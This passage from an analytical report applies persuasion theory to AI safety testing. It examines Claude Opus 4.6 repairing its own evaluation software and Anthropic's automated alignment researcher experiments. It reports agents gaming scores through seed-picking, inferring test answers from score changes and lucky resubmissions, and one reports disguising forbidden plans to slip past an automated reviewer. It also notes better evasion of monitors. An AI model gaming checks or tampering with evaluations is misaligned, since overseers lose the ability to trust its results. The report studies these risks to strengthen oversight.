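The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. Before any training, the small model moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points with a single message but did not move Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.81 points against Mistral-7B over three rounds. Gains this large are hard to attribute to Bayesian persuasion, because Bayes plausibility would limit the average gain to one point if a receiver had an accurate prior, held a view in proportion to its belief and rounded it to the nearest of the seven points. Some of these receivers probably started with mistaken views or were too easily persuaded.

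Cheng and You offer evidence that their setup is realistic. They had 45 people review 149 exchanges between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, and report that the receiver's changes of view were reasonable in direction and size. They also found larger gains when the receiver began with medium to high confidence in the claim, which they consider consistent with the theory. Larger senders varied their messages more from round to round. Cheng and You interpret this as adaptive disclosure, although a model might vary its wording without revealing anything new.

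The result applies only partly to AI systems that propose safety tests, because these senders wrote arguments instead of designing experiments whose results they could not control. In the training setup, the sender learned the state before writing, and the receiver saw the message but not the rule that produced it, so the sender lacked the commitment that defines Bayesian persuasion. The reward also depended only on the receiver's final view, not on whether the arguments were sound. A closer test would give a language model the sliders from the urn game and compare the error rates it chose with the theoretical optimum, first with a Bayesian program as the receiver and then with people.

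## Claude Opus 4.6 and the tools that tested it

A laboratory can choose every safety test itself and still depend on the AI if the AI repairs the software that runs the tests. In early 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated that same model, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). (A system card is the report on a model's abilities and safety that a company publishes when it releases the model.) Anthropic warned that a misaligned model "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities".

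Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant in this case because it thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It reported no tampering, though it described no audit of the code the model had changed. It warned that staff in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and said it was monitoring the risk and developing mitigations.

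In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose main objections included how much of the evaluation Opus 4.6 and other Claude models were doing. Mowshowitz thought that he would probably have accepted the release after proper testing, but that there had not been enough time for it.

Anthropic's second reason is also partly circular, because some of the evidence about the model's goals may have come from software that the model had repaired. Other evidence came from outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, which ran their own tests. To judge whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could. But Anthropic also found that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without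 automated monitors noticing.

Anthropic's later corrections to the card show how directly evaluation software affects a score. An improved program for detecting cheating flagged three more unintended solutions in a test of web research, and Anthropic lowered the model's score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The correction was tiny, but a change that raised a score could look just as routine.

### When the report may not come from the announced test

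When an AI chooses a test openly, the human can calculate how much evidence a pass provides. Suppose instead that the AI in the running example repairs the scoring program, and the program then counts crashed runs as passes. The protocol still gives a false-pass rate of one in six, and the log still lists every run, but the true rate is now higher, so the human no longer knows for certain what the test measures.

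*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this problem. The sender announces an official test. With a fixed probability, called the report's *credibility*, the receiver gets the test's actual result. Otherwise the sender learns the state and reports whatever result it likes. The receiver knows the credibility but cannot tell whether the reported result came from the test or was chosen by the sender. At a credibility of 1 the model is ordinary Bayesian persuasion, and at 0 it is cheap talk. The urn experiments in the previous section used a two-action version of the model, with credibilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.2.

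Suppose the credibility in the running example is 0.9. Whenever the AI can alter the report, it reports a pass, because it gains from every release. If the announced test passes every safe model and a share u of unsafe ones, the chance that an unsafe model ends up with a pass is 0.9u + 0.1. The human releases after a pass only if this chance is at most 1/6, so

u ≤ (1/6 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.074

The AI therefore announces a test with a false-pass rate of about 7%, instead of the 17% it would announce if it could not alter reports. Of the 120 unsafe models in every 300, the AI alters the reports on 12, and the stricter test passes 8 of the other 108. In total, 20 unsafe models pass, the same number as when the AI cannot alter reports, and the human still releases two-thirds of all models.

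At a credibility of 0.8, the AI alters the reports on 24 of the 120 unsafe models. Even if the announced test catches all the others, the passing group contains 180 safe models and 24 unsafe ones, so only 88% of it is safe. The human then refuses every model, whatever test the AI announces. The lowest credibility at which she will approve any model is 5/6. At that level, the altered reports produce 20 unsafe passes, the most she will tolerate, so the announced test has to be fully revealing.

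| Credibility | False-pass rate of the announced test | Belief after a pass if nobody could alter reports | Correct belief after a pass | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 90% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 12.3% | 92% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 7.4% | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| 5/6 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 100% | 88% | 0% |

Lipnowski and colleagues call the sudden drop a *collapse of trust*. They prove that one occurs, for some prior and some level of credibility, whenever the sender benefits from being able to commit. It rarely occurs right at full credibility, because a very small doubt about the report lowers the sender's payoff only slightly unless the receiver insists on certainty.

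A stricter release threshold, however, means the human can tolerate less alteration. The highest rate of alteration she can tolerate equals the highest false-pass rate she would accept, which is about 1.5% for a threshold of 99%. The strict rule that helped her in the section on drug trials therefore works only if she is almost sure that nobody has altered the report.

In the Opus 4.6 case, people chose the tests, so low credibility hurts them more. Suppose a human picks a fully revealing test. Her expected payoff is 0.6 with full credibility. If credibility is 0.9, one unsafe model in ten passes anyway, and her payoff falls to 0.24. At 0.8, she can no longer act on a pass and gets 0. She cannot make up for the doubt with a stricter test, as an AI designing its own test can, because hers is already the best possible.

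Ordinary bugs do less damage than this. If a fault replaced one report in five with a coin toss, a fully revealing test would pass 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones, and a pass would still raise her belief that the model is safe to 93%. Alterations do the most harm when they all favour a pass, which can happen without anyone intending it. If staff ask a model to debug the software only when a score is disappointing, the faults that lower scores will be fixed and those that raise them will remain.

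### How an unsafe model would have behaved

In this calculation, only alterations that benefit unsafe models matter, because safe models pass anyway. An average credibility of 0.9 can therefore be misleading. Suppose safe models never alter a report and unsafe models succeed in altering theirs in a quarter of cases. Since 40% of models are unsafe, the average is still 0.9, but a pass now raises the human's belief to 86% at most, and she refuses. If only unsafe models alter reports, the average has to be at least 0.93 for a pass to persuade her.

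Lipnowski and colleagues have a more general version of their model in which credibility can vary with the state. In their 2019 working paper, they also study a sender who tries to persuade a whole population with a public report. This sender most wants its reports to be immune to its own influence when the state is bad, because that makes good news believable.

Anthropic's two reasons for judging the risk insignificant raise the prior that Opus 4.6 is safe. They don't bear on how likely the model would have been to alter the results if it had been unsafe, but another of Anthropic's claims does. In a separate report on sabotage risk, which METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from an assessment like the one it had undergone. If that is right, the assessment would probably have exposed an unsafe Opus 4.6. But the claim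 assumes that the assessment worked as intended, and the repairs put that in doubt.

The credibility of the tests still matters when the prior is high. A fully revealing test nearly doubles the expected payoff even for a human who is already 95% sure that a model is safe. If unsafe models could always alter their reports, the test would catch none of them and wouldn't raise the payoff.

### When doubt helps the reader

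Lower credibility never helps the human in a yes-or-no decision when the AI designs the test, since her payoff is 0 with or without it. It can help her if she has a third option. In the main example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state commissions a report from the central bank to persuade a firm to invest. The example's numbers can also describe a model release.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A full release gives the human a payoff of 1 if the model is safe and -1 if it is unsafe. A restricted release gives her 3/4 if it is safe and -1/4 if it is unsafe. She therefore holds the model back if she thinks the chance that it is safe is below 25%, releases it fully if she thinks the chance is above 75%, and restricts its release in between. The AI gets 2 from a full release and 1 from a restricted one.

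With full credibility, the AI's best test leaves her belief at 25% or 75% with equal probability. She chooses a restricted release after the worse result and a full one after the better result. On average, the AI gets 1.5 and she gets 0.25, the same as she would have got from a restricted release without a test.

If credibility falls to 2/3, that test no longer persuades her to release a model fully, because too many of the good results would be altered reports. The AI now does best by announcing a fully revealing test. Out of 300 models, all 150 safe ones pass, and so do 50 of the 150 unsafe ones, because the AI alters their reports. A passing model is 75% likely to be safe, so she releases it fully, and she holds back every model that fails. Her payoff rises to 0.33, while the AI's falls to 1.33. Lipnowski and colleagues call this *productive mistrust*.

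A laboratory would struggle to use this effect as a safeguard. If credibility falls any further, the AI cannot do better than a test that reveals nothing, and the human's payoff drops back to 0.25. A fully revealing test that nobody could tamper with would also give her a higher payoff, 0.5.

### Counting the results

A human who cannot inspect the software may still be able to count how many models pass. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study a receiver who sees only how often each message appears. The sender can secretly depart from the announced test as long as those frequencies stay the same. Lin and Liu call the announced test credible if the sender could not gain from any such departure. "Swap-proof" is a clearer name here because this report already uses "credibility" to mean a probability.

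In their example, a dealer sells used cars, of which 30% are good, to a buyer who will buy any car that is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer's best announced test passes every good car and three in seven of the bad ones, as in the courtroom example. But the dealer would rather keep a good car than a bad one, so it can secretly fail all the good cars and pass an equal number of additional bad ones. The pass rate is still 60%, but every car that passes is bad. A buyer who foresees this buys nothing, and Lin and Liu show that no announced test can then be useful to the buyer.

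The result is different for a school that wants employers to hire all its graduates but gains more when they hire an able one. A swap would replace able graduates with weak ones, so the school has no reason to make one, and its best grading policy is swap-proof.

In the running example, the AI gains the same amount from releasing any model, so it gains nothing from a swap and every test is swap-proof. The human can then check the pass rate instead of assuming that the AI sticks to the announced test. This result depends on the AI being exactly indifferent between safe and unsafe models. Of 300 models, the human expects 200 to pass, 180 of them safe. An AI with even a slight preference for releasing unsafe models could pass all 120 unsafe models and only 80 safe ones. The human would count 200 passes, find nothing wrong, and lose 3.3 per model on average.

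The check also requires a large enough number of results. A laboratory that evaluates one new model gets a single verdict, so it would have to count something inside the test, such as how many of several thousand answers the scoring program marked as dangerous. A corrupted program could still mark the wrong answers as dangerous while getting the total right.

### Limiting what the AI may use

In practice the human may not know whether the AI would make such swaps. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much information she should give an AI that either shares her goals completely or wants the exact opposite. In their medical setting, the human knows from past data what share of patients need a treatment. She lets the AI use one more attribute of the patients, such as the pattern of their irregular heartbeats, without knowing how it relates to their need for treatment. The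 AI tells her how the two are related, and she treats every group in which it says at least half need treatment.

She can check how many patients have the attribute and that the AI's figures add up to the known total, but not whether the AI has matched need to the right patients. Fudenberg and Liang point out that the false reports their AI can make are the same as the secret departures in Lin and Liu's model.

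Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment. Correct treatment is worth 1, needless treatment −1, and no treatment 0. The attribute splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and everyone in the smaller group needs treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the human's payoff is 0.4. A misaligned AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. These figures also imply that 40% of patients need treatment, so the human treats the larger group, in which nobody needs it, and gets −0.6.

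The human can reduce this risk by choosing an attribute that marks fewer patients. If it marks 10%, the AI can get only those patients treated. To get the other 90% treated, it would have to claim that at least half of them, or 45% of all patients, need treatment, and she knows that only 40% do. She gains 0.1 if the AI is aligned and loses 0.1 if it is not. This works only if the attribute marks fewer than 20% of patients, because at 20%, half of the remaining 80% could account for the whole 40%.

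| Share of patients the attribute marks | Payoff, best case | Payoff, worst case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Above 1/2 |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below 1/3 |

The choice is simpler when the past data are a good guide. If fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients in every known group need treatment, each unit of possible gain carries an equal possible loss. The human should then give the AI full use of the attribute if it is more likely to be aligned than not, and no use of it otherwise. If several groups fall between those two limits, she should first restrict the AI in the group where the share needing treatment is furthest from 50%. She should start at a 12.5% chance of misalignment in a group where 65% need treatment, but only at about 48% in a group where 52% do.

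Mistakes matter more in a release decision, because releasing an unsafe model loses nine times what releasing a safe one gains. Suppose the human in the running example asks the AI which internal measurements indicate that a model is safe. If the measurement singles out 10 models in 100, she gains 0.1 when the AI is aligned and loses 0.9 in the worst case, so she should use it only if the chance of misalignment is below 10%. If it splits the models into groups of 40 and 60, she gains 0.6 when an aligned AI identifies all 60 safe ones. A misaligned AI can say that the 40 unsafe models are all safe and that only 20 of the other 60 are. She then releases all 40 unsafe models and loses 3.6, so this split is worth using only if the chance of misalignment is below about 14%.

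These losses are worst cases. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the misaligned AI knows the truth about every patient and wants only to harm the human. They also assume that the attribute is related to need in whatever way suits the AI best. An AI rewarded merely for high scores would do less damage.

The same kind of limit could apply to repairs to evaluation software. If code the model has changed decides only a random tenth of the verdicts, the credibility of the results cannot fall below 0.9. The limit gives much less protection if the model can choose which verdicts its code decides, because a tenth of all verdicts could cover a quarter of the unsafe models, which is more than the human in the running example can tolerate.

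A laboratory can also check verdicts against known cases, which the human in the medical example cannot do. It could run the repaired software on models that it has deliberately made unsafe. If the software passed one in six of them, the chance of 17 consecutive failures would be less than 5%. Ruling out a pass rate of 1.5%, the limit for a threshold of 99%, would take about 200 consecutive failures. The test only works if the software treats these models like any others, and a capable model that wanted to protect its changes might make the software treat them differently. The laboratory would have less to check if the model under test never had access to the scoring code, an arrangement that comes up again with Anthropic's automated alignment researchers.

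## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In two experiments published in 2026, Anthropic let teams of Claude agents propose ways to train other models, write the code, run experiments and choose what to try next. People kept control of the final test by picking the problem and the benchmarks and keeping the scoring program outside the agents' workspaces. Anthropic calls an agent of this kind an *automated alignment researcher* (AAR).

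The unknown fact is whether a training method works in general. An agent's score rises if it finds a method that does, but also if the method suits only the test data, if the agent gets lucky, or if it finds a flaw in the test.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April) describes an experiment in which nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model when the only available teacher is less capable. People may face this problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a 0.5-billion-parameter model stood in for the human supervisors. It judged which of two chat replies was better, often wrongly, and a 4-billion-parameter model learned from its judgements. A good training method helps the larger model draw on what it already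 knows and outperform its teacher.

The score was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if trained on correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A method that leaves the student at 60% has a PGR of 0.

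Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The agents had the researchers' code to build on. They also worked 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight-hour days for a week would work 112.

Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internals or changing the weight of each training example. A second team of nine agents had no assigned directions and soon settled on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), this team still reached almost three times the human score. The agents made less progress when given more detailed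 guidance, either a fixed workflow to follow or a list of specific ideas to start from.

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new subjects, changing only the settings. The better one scored 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking computer code, about double the human result on code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's guesses from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

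Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The technical report identifies this idea as a method with a PGR of 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 remains untested at that scale. Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes the tested idea as the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to extract a strong enough signal from the production model, and they tried only a simple way of doing so. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

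### Lucky seeds and other ways to raise a score

The agents never had the correct labels for the test. They could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned a score each time. Some of them used the server to raise their scores without improving their methods.

One way was to pick random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples, so one method produces slightly different models from different seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many seeds, kept the one with the best test score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. This is a real case of running an experiment many times and reporting the best result. The one difference from the theoretical case is that the agent had to query the server to find out which seed was best, so Anthropic could in principle count the attempts.

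Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions stopped the agents' tricks only when the limit was extremely tight, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the tricks reappeared.

Simple statistics suggest why a looser limit on attempts does so little to reduce the inflation from seed picking. If scores from different seeds follow a bell curve, the best score is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean with 1,000 seeds, 2.5 with 100, and 1.5 with 10. Cutting the number of attempts from 1,000 to 100 therefore removes less than a quarter of the inflation.

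Other agents found shortcuts. The most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher and choose that answer. Some agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, and some worked out the correct answers to individual test questions from changes in the score. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they fixed one weakness, the agents found others.

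Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks, so they do not invalidate the results. The main competition used only the chat data, which had proved harder to exploit. But Wen and colleagues report that on maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the part of the test meant to be unfamiliar. A test kept from the agents can therefore share the flaws of the data they trained on. The best method's transfer to maths and code is better evidence for it than its score of 0.97 on chat, because the agents developed the method without feedback on either subject.

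### Four safeguards

The August experiment, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had stronger protections. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to mitigate the failure in a small open model. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests). Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

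The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks, whose names they knew but whose test questions they never saw. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the *headroom closed*, the gain from training as a share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero or less. A method that closed 80% of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0.

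Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper that set out the method, the reasoning behind it, the data and the settings. In a form of pre-registration, the system froze this text before there were any results and later published it unchanged beside the result. This stopped an agent from inventing a new rationale for a method that happened to succeed, but the agent could still write as many papers as it had time for.

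An automated reviewer then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model's answers. Another check compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Approval covered only that exact code, so an agent that edited it had to apply again. These checks made the agent's commitment believable, since people could expect the method in the paper to be the one that ran. But the code reviewer was itself Claude Opus 4.8 and may have shared the agents' blind spots.

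The agents submitted a trained model, and a separate evaluator tested it and returned only summary scores. The evaluator also disqualified models whose general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions had clearly declined. In April, the agents had submitted predictions instead, which allowed them to change one answer and see how the score changed.

Finally, each failure had a hidden benchmark. It was stored in a separate user account that the agents could not read, and it was not named in their briefing.

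Passing a hidden benchmark is stronger evidence that a method works than passing one the team has been working on. Suppose a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing a benchmark by luck. A team that tries 150 worthless methods will almost certainly find one that passes, so that pass is almost no evidence. But if people test only the winner on a hidden benchmark, a worthless winner has just a 5% chance of passing. If they thought the winner was 50% likely to work, and working methods always pass, a pass raises their estimate to 95%. If they instead tested the top three methods and reported only the best result, three worthless methods would have a 14% chance of producing a pass, so a pass would raise their estimate only to 88%.

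### What the methods achieved

The figures in Chen and colleagues' paper show large improvements on the visible benchmarks for most failures. The hidden benchmarks differed from the visible ones to varying degrees.

| Alignment failure | Headroom closed by the best method | What the hidden benchmark used |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | A new dataset with different incentives to deceive |
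| Prompt injection | 79% | Agents using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | New occupations, in scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Another regulation, from one of the visible benchmarks |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from one of the visible benchmarks |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
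| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback from a user |

The top method for each failure beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. If the methods were worthless and each had an even chance of beating the untrained model, this would happen about one time in a thousand.

Chen and colleagues also tested one method per failure on larger models and in realistic conversations. For each failure, they chose the leading method with the best score on the hidden benchmark. This choice made the hidden benchmark less independent, so they relied on an audit called Petri, which had played no part in any selection. In Petri, one AI invents situations that might bring out the bad behaviour, and an AI judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The chosen methods made the models safer for almost every failure and length of conversation. Gains on the hidden benchmarks also held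 on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

A higher benchmark score did not always mean a better audit result. On deception, the untrained model's audit score was 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered it to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, and a mid-ranked method lowered that to 2.5 and the winner to 2.1. The agents' progress from the middle of the leaderboard to the top therefore added little safety in these audits. Luck in the benchmark scores may partly explain this, but Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures and treat the pattern as an open question.

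The check on general ability was also weak. All ten reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These methods still passed the check because it used only 200 questions, too few to rule out a drop of that size. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), has a more cautious title and claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

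### What happens when the benchmark is too narrow

The gains depended on people choosing several different benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the headroom. On two benchmarks the team had not worked on, the same method widened the headroom by 12% on one and closed 2% of it on the other. Three more teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark, made progress on their own benchmark, but their winning methods produced almost no average change on the other tests.

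Someone who saw only the 71% would have thought the problem mostly solved, although the result was accurate and the team had broken no rules. An AI free to choose the benchmark could have produced the same misleading result just by choosing that one. Choosing a benchmark gives the same power as choosing which fault to investigate, and here the effect appears in real data. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to foresee which benchmark will lead to methods that work elsewhere, so even a well-meaning choice may go wrong.

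Leaving out a check can mislead as much as leaving out a benchmark. In a larger experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their best accepted method scored 21.6 on a combined measure of headroom closed. Another method scored 48.0 and would have been the headline result, but it was rejected under the rules because the model had started to refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had added this check in advance because refusing more often is the easiest way for a model to look safer.

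### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. Each had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds.

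The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. The paper's figures show that the agents' method closed 67% of the headroom on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents. They had many rounds of feedback, while the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. On jailbreaks, the agents took 14.5 hours to beat the best of the seven human ideas, so their early proposals were no better than what people had written without feedback. The scoring was also harsh on a single attempt, because an idea could score zero by failing to improve just one benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check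 on general ability.

The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. If 150 equally good methods each took a separate test of 200 questions and answered half of them correctly on average, the best would score about 59% by luck alone. The bias in the experiment was probably smaller, because the methods differed in quality and each was tested on several benchmarks. Chen and colleagues accept both limitations and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced stronger ideas.

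### Human directions and the convergence of ideas

In another test, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each began from one of the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them. The finding applies only to the choice of method, since people chose the failures and benchmarks in all 60 runs. The agents also always started by reading a survey of published research, so they drew on human ideas even in the unguided runs.

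This seems to contradict the April experiment, in which assigned directions helped a great deal. The difference may be that the April directions kept the agents apart, while most of the August runs gave a whole team the same idea. Chen and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks by giving each of five agents a different human idea. The teams explored more widely, but only for about the first 20 methods, and their final results were no better.

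They measured the variety of ideas in bits. With eight families of methods, 3 bits means the agents use all eight equally often, and 0 means they use only one. The teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, and the teams with one shared idea started at 1.5. In the second half of the runs, all the teams were at about 0.4 bits, which is equivalent to drawing 92% of the methods from one family and the rest from another. In the main experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

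Convergence did not obviously hurt the agents' scores, and the agents sometimes switched to a different type of training when it worked better. But convergence leaves people's beliefs about the neglected methods at their priors. These agents were proposing methods, and it is unclear whether they would converge as strongly when proposing safety tests.

### Cheating and intent

After each August run, an automated monitor searched the agents' work, including their written reasoning, for cheating. It found 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark. In eight, an agent tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Some cases belong to more than one group.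 Only one of the 39 reached the top three on a leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission, and none became a reported method.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs. The rate of undetected cheating, which is unknown, matters more to someone deciding how far to trust the results.

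Anthropic asked the agents to raise a score, and they did, sometimes by breaking the rules. That is not evidence that they intended to persuade anyone, and nothing in either experiment suggests that they cared whether anyone believed a model was safe. The eight disguised plans come closest to showing such an intent, because there an agent did try to mislead a reviewer. But in the reasoning that Chen and colleagues quote, the agent was trying to get a method past an automated check. Whatever the agent's purpose, an inflated score would mislead a reader who took it at face value.

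### Who held the sender's role

In both of Anthropic's experiments, people designed the deciding test and so held the sender's role.

| | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the deciding test | Anthropic's researchers | Anthropic's researchers |
| What the agents chose | Methods, their own experiments, what to submit | Methods, training data, what to submit |
| Fixed before any result | The test and the score | The tests and the score, and each method's paper and code |
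| Hidden from the agents | The correct labels | The test questions and one whole benchmark |
| Attempts at the visible test | Unlimited | About 150 methods for most failures |

An agent in this position is like a drug company that must pass a trial designed by the regulator. It cannot choose the test's false-pass rate, but it can raise its chance of a lucky pass by trying many times. In private experimentation, the experimenter can hide tests from the evaluator, whereas here people keep the benchmark hidden from the agents, who know almost nothing about it.

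The agents still had some of the sender's influence, since they chose which kinds of methods anyone would learn about. In April they also ran many ablations of their own to find out which parts of a method mattered. Anyone who used those ablations to understand why a method worked would be relying on experiments that the AI had chosen.

One further part of the August work was closer to how a company might use such agents, but it gave people less independent evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. But the agent was working towards a better score on the Petri audit, which in the main experiment had been the final test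 that no agent worked towards, so the 65% is more like a score on a visible benchmark than on a hidden one.

### Research that no benchmark can score

Both experiments used problems with a measurable goal, and Anthropic says it chose the April problem because it was unusually well suited to automation. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research is different. Their argument assumes that the AI agents are not secretly working against people.

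They call a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear standard of success, and *hard to supervise* if human judgements about it are also systematically wrong. Such tasks include judging how much a test result reveals about a model's behaviour in real use, combining many results into one estimate of the chance that a model is safe, and deciding which research directions deserve resources.

Combining results is difficult because they can all be wrong for the same reason, even if each study is sound on its own terms. In the running example, the human starts out 60% sure that a model is safe. Suppose an agent produces ten studies, all of which favour safety. A safe model would always pass each study, and an unsafe one would pass a third of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 1 in 89,000. Now suppose that all ten rest on one assumption about how models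 work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, unsafe models pass every study. The chance that the model is unsafe is then 1 in 16, and further studies based on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to find. If training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, the errors that survive will be those that reviewers tend to miss. The result resembles persuasion, although nobody intended it. AI mistakes may also be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals to the model under test that the experiment is about scheming, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors. They may also produce more work than people can review carefully, or arguments that people cannot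 follow.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on later work to expose mistakes, as most fields do, because an overconfident assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They discuss two remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks people can check and hope that the skill carries over to tasks people can't check, but someone would then have to verify that it did. Or developers could divide a hard question into parts that people can judge, but existing schemes have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are related.

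Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mainly conceptual. They do not measure how many undetected errors AI research contains compared with human research, and they grant that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Anthropic's results support parts of their case. Nobody foresaw the April tricks, even though the problem had a clear score, and the single-benchmark teams' results show how easily a measurable proxy can diverge from the real goal.

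Chen and colleagues cite the argument and reply that their own work is comparatively safe because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a method works. The later version refers instead to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because fallible humans chose the benchmarks. The safeguards kept the agents from interfering with that choice but could not ensure that it was a good one.

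Wen and colleagues are more hopeful about fuzzy research. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked in general, people could use it to train AI systems for tasks that people can judge only imperfectly. This would work only if the method carried over to tasks where nobody has the correct answers. The April methods carried over unevenly even to tasks where the researchers had the correct answers, and the researchers needed a further test each time to find out whether a method carried over.

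Bowkis and colleagues place the April experiment at an early stage of automation, when people still define the measure of success. They expect agents to propose their own measures later, and warn that a flaw in such a measure would spread to all the research that optimises it. An agent that chose the measure would also choose the deciding experiment. A hidden benchmark would protect people only if they could still design one themselves.

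## Research agents left to choose their own analyses

Anthropic's agents could not choose what counted as success. In much research, however, someone has to choose which data to use, how to measure things, which statistical model to fit and what to conclude from the estimates. A complete set of these choices is a *specification*, and trying many specifications before reporting a favourable one is *specification search*.

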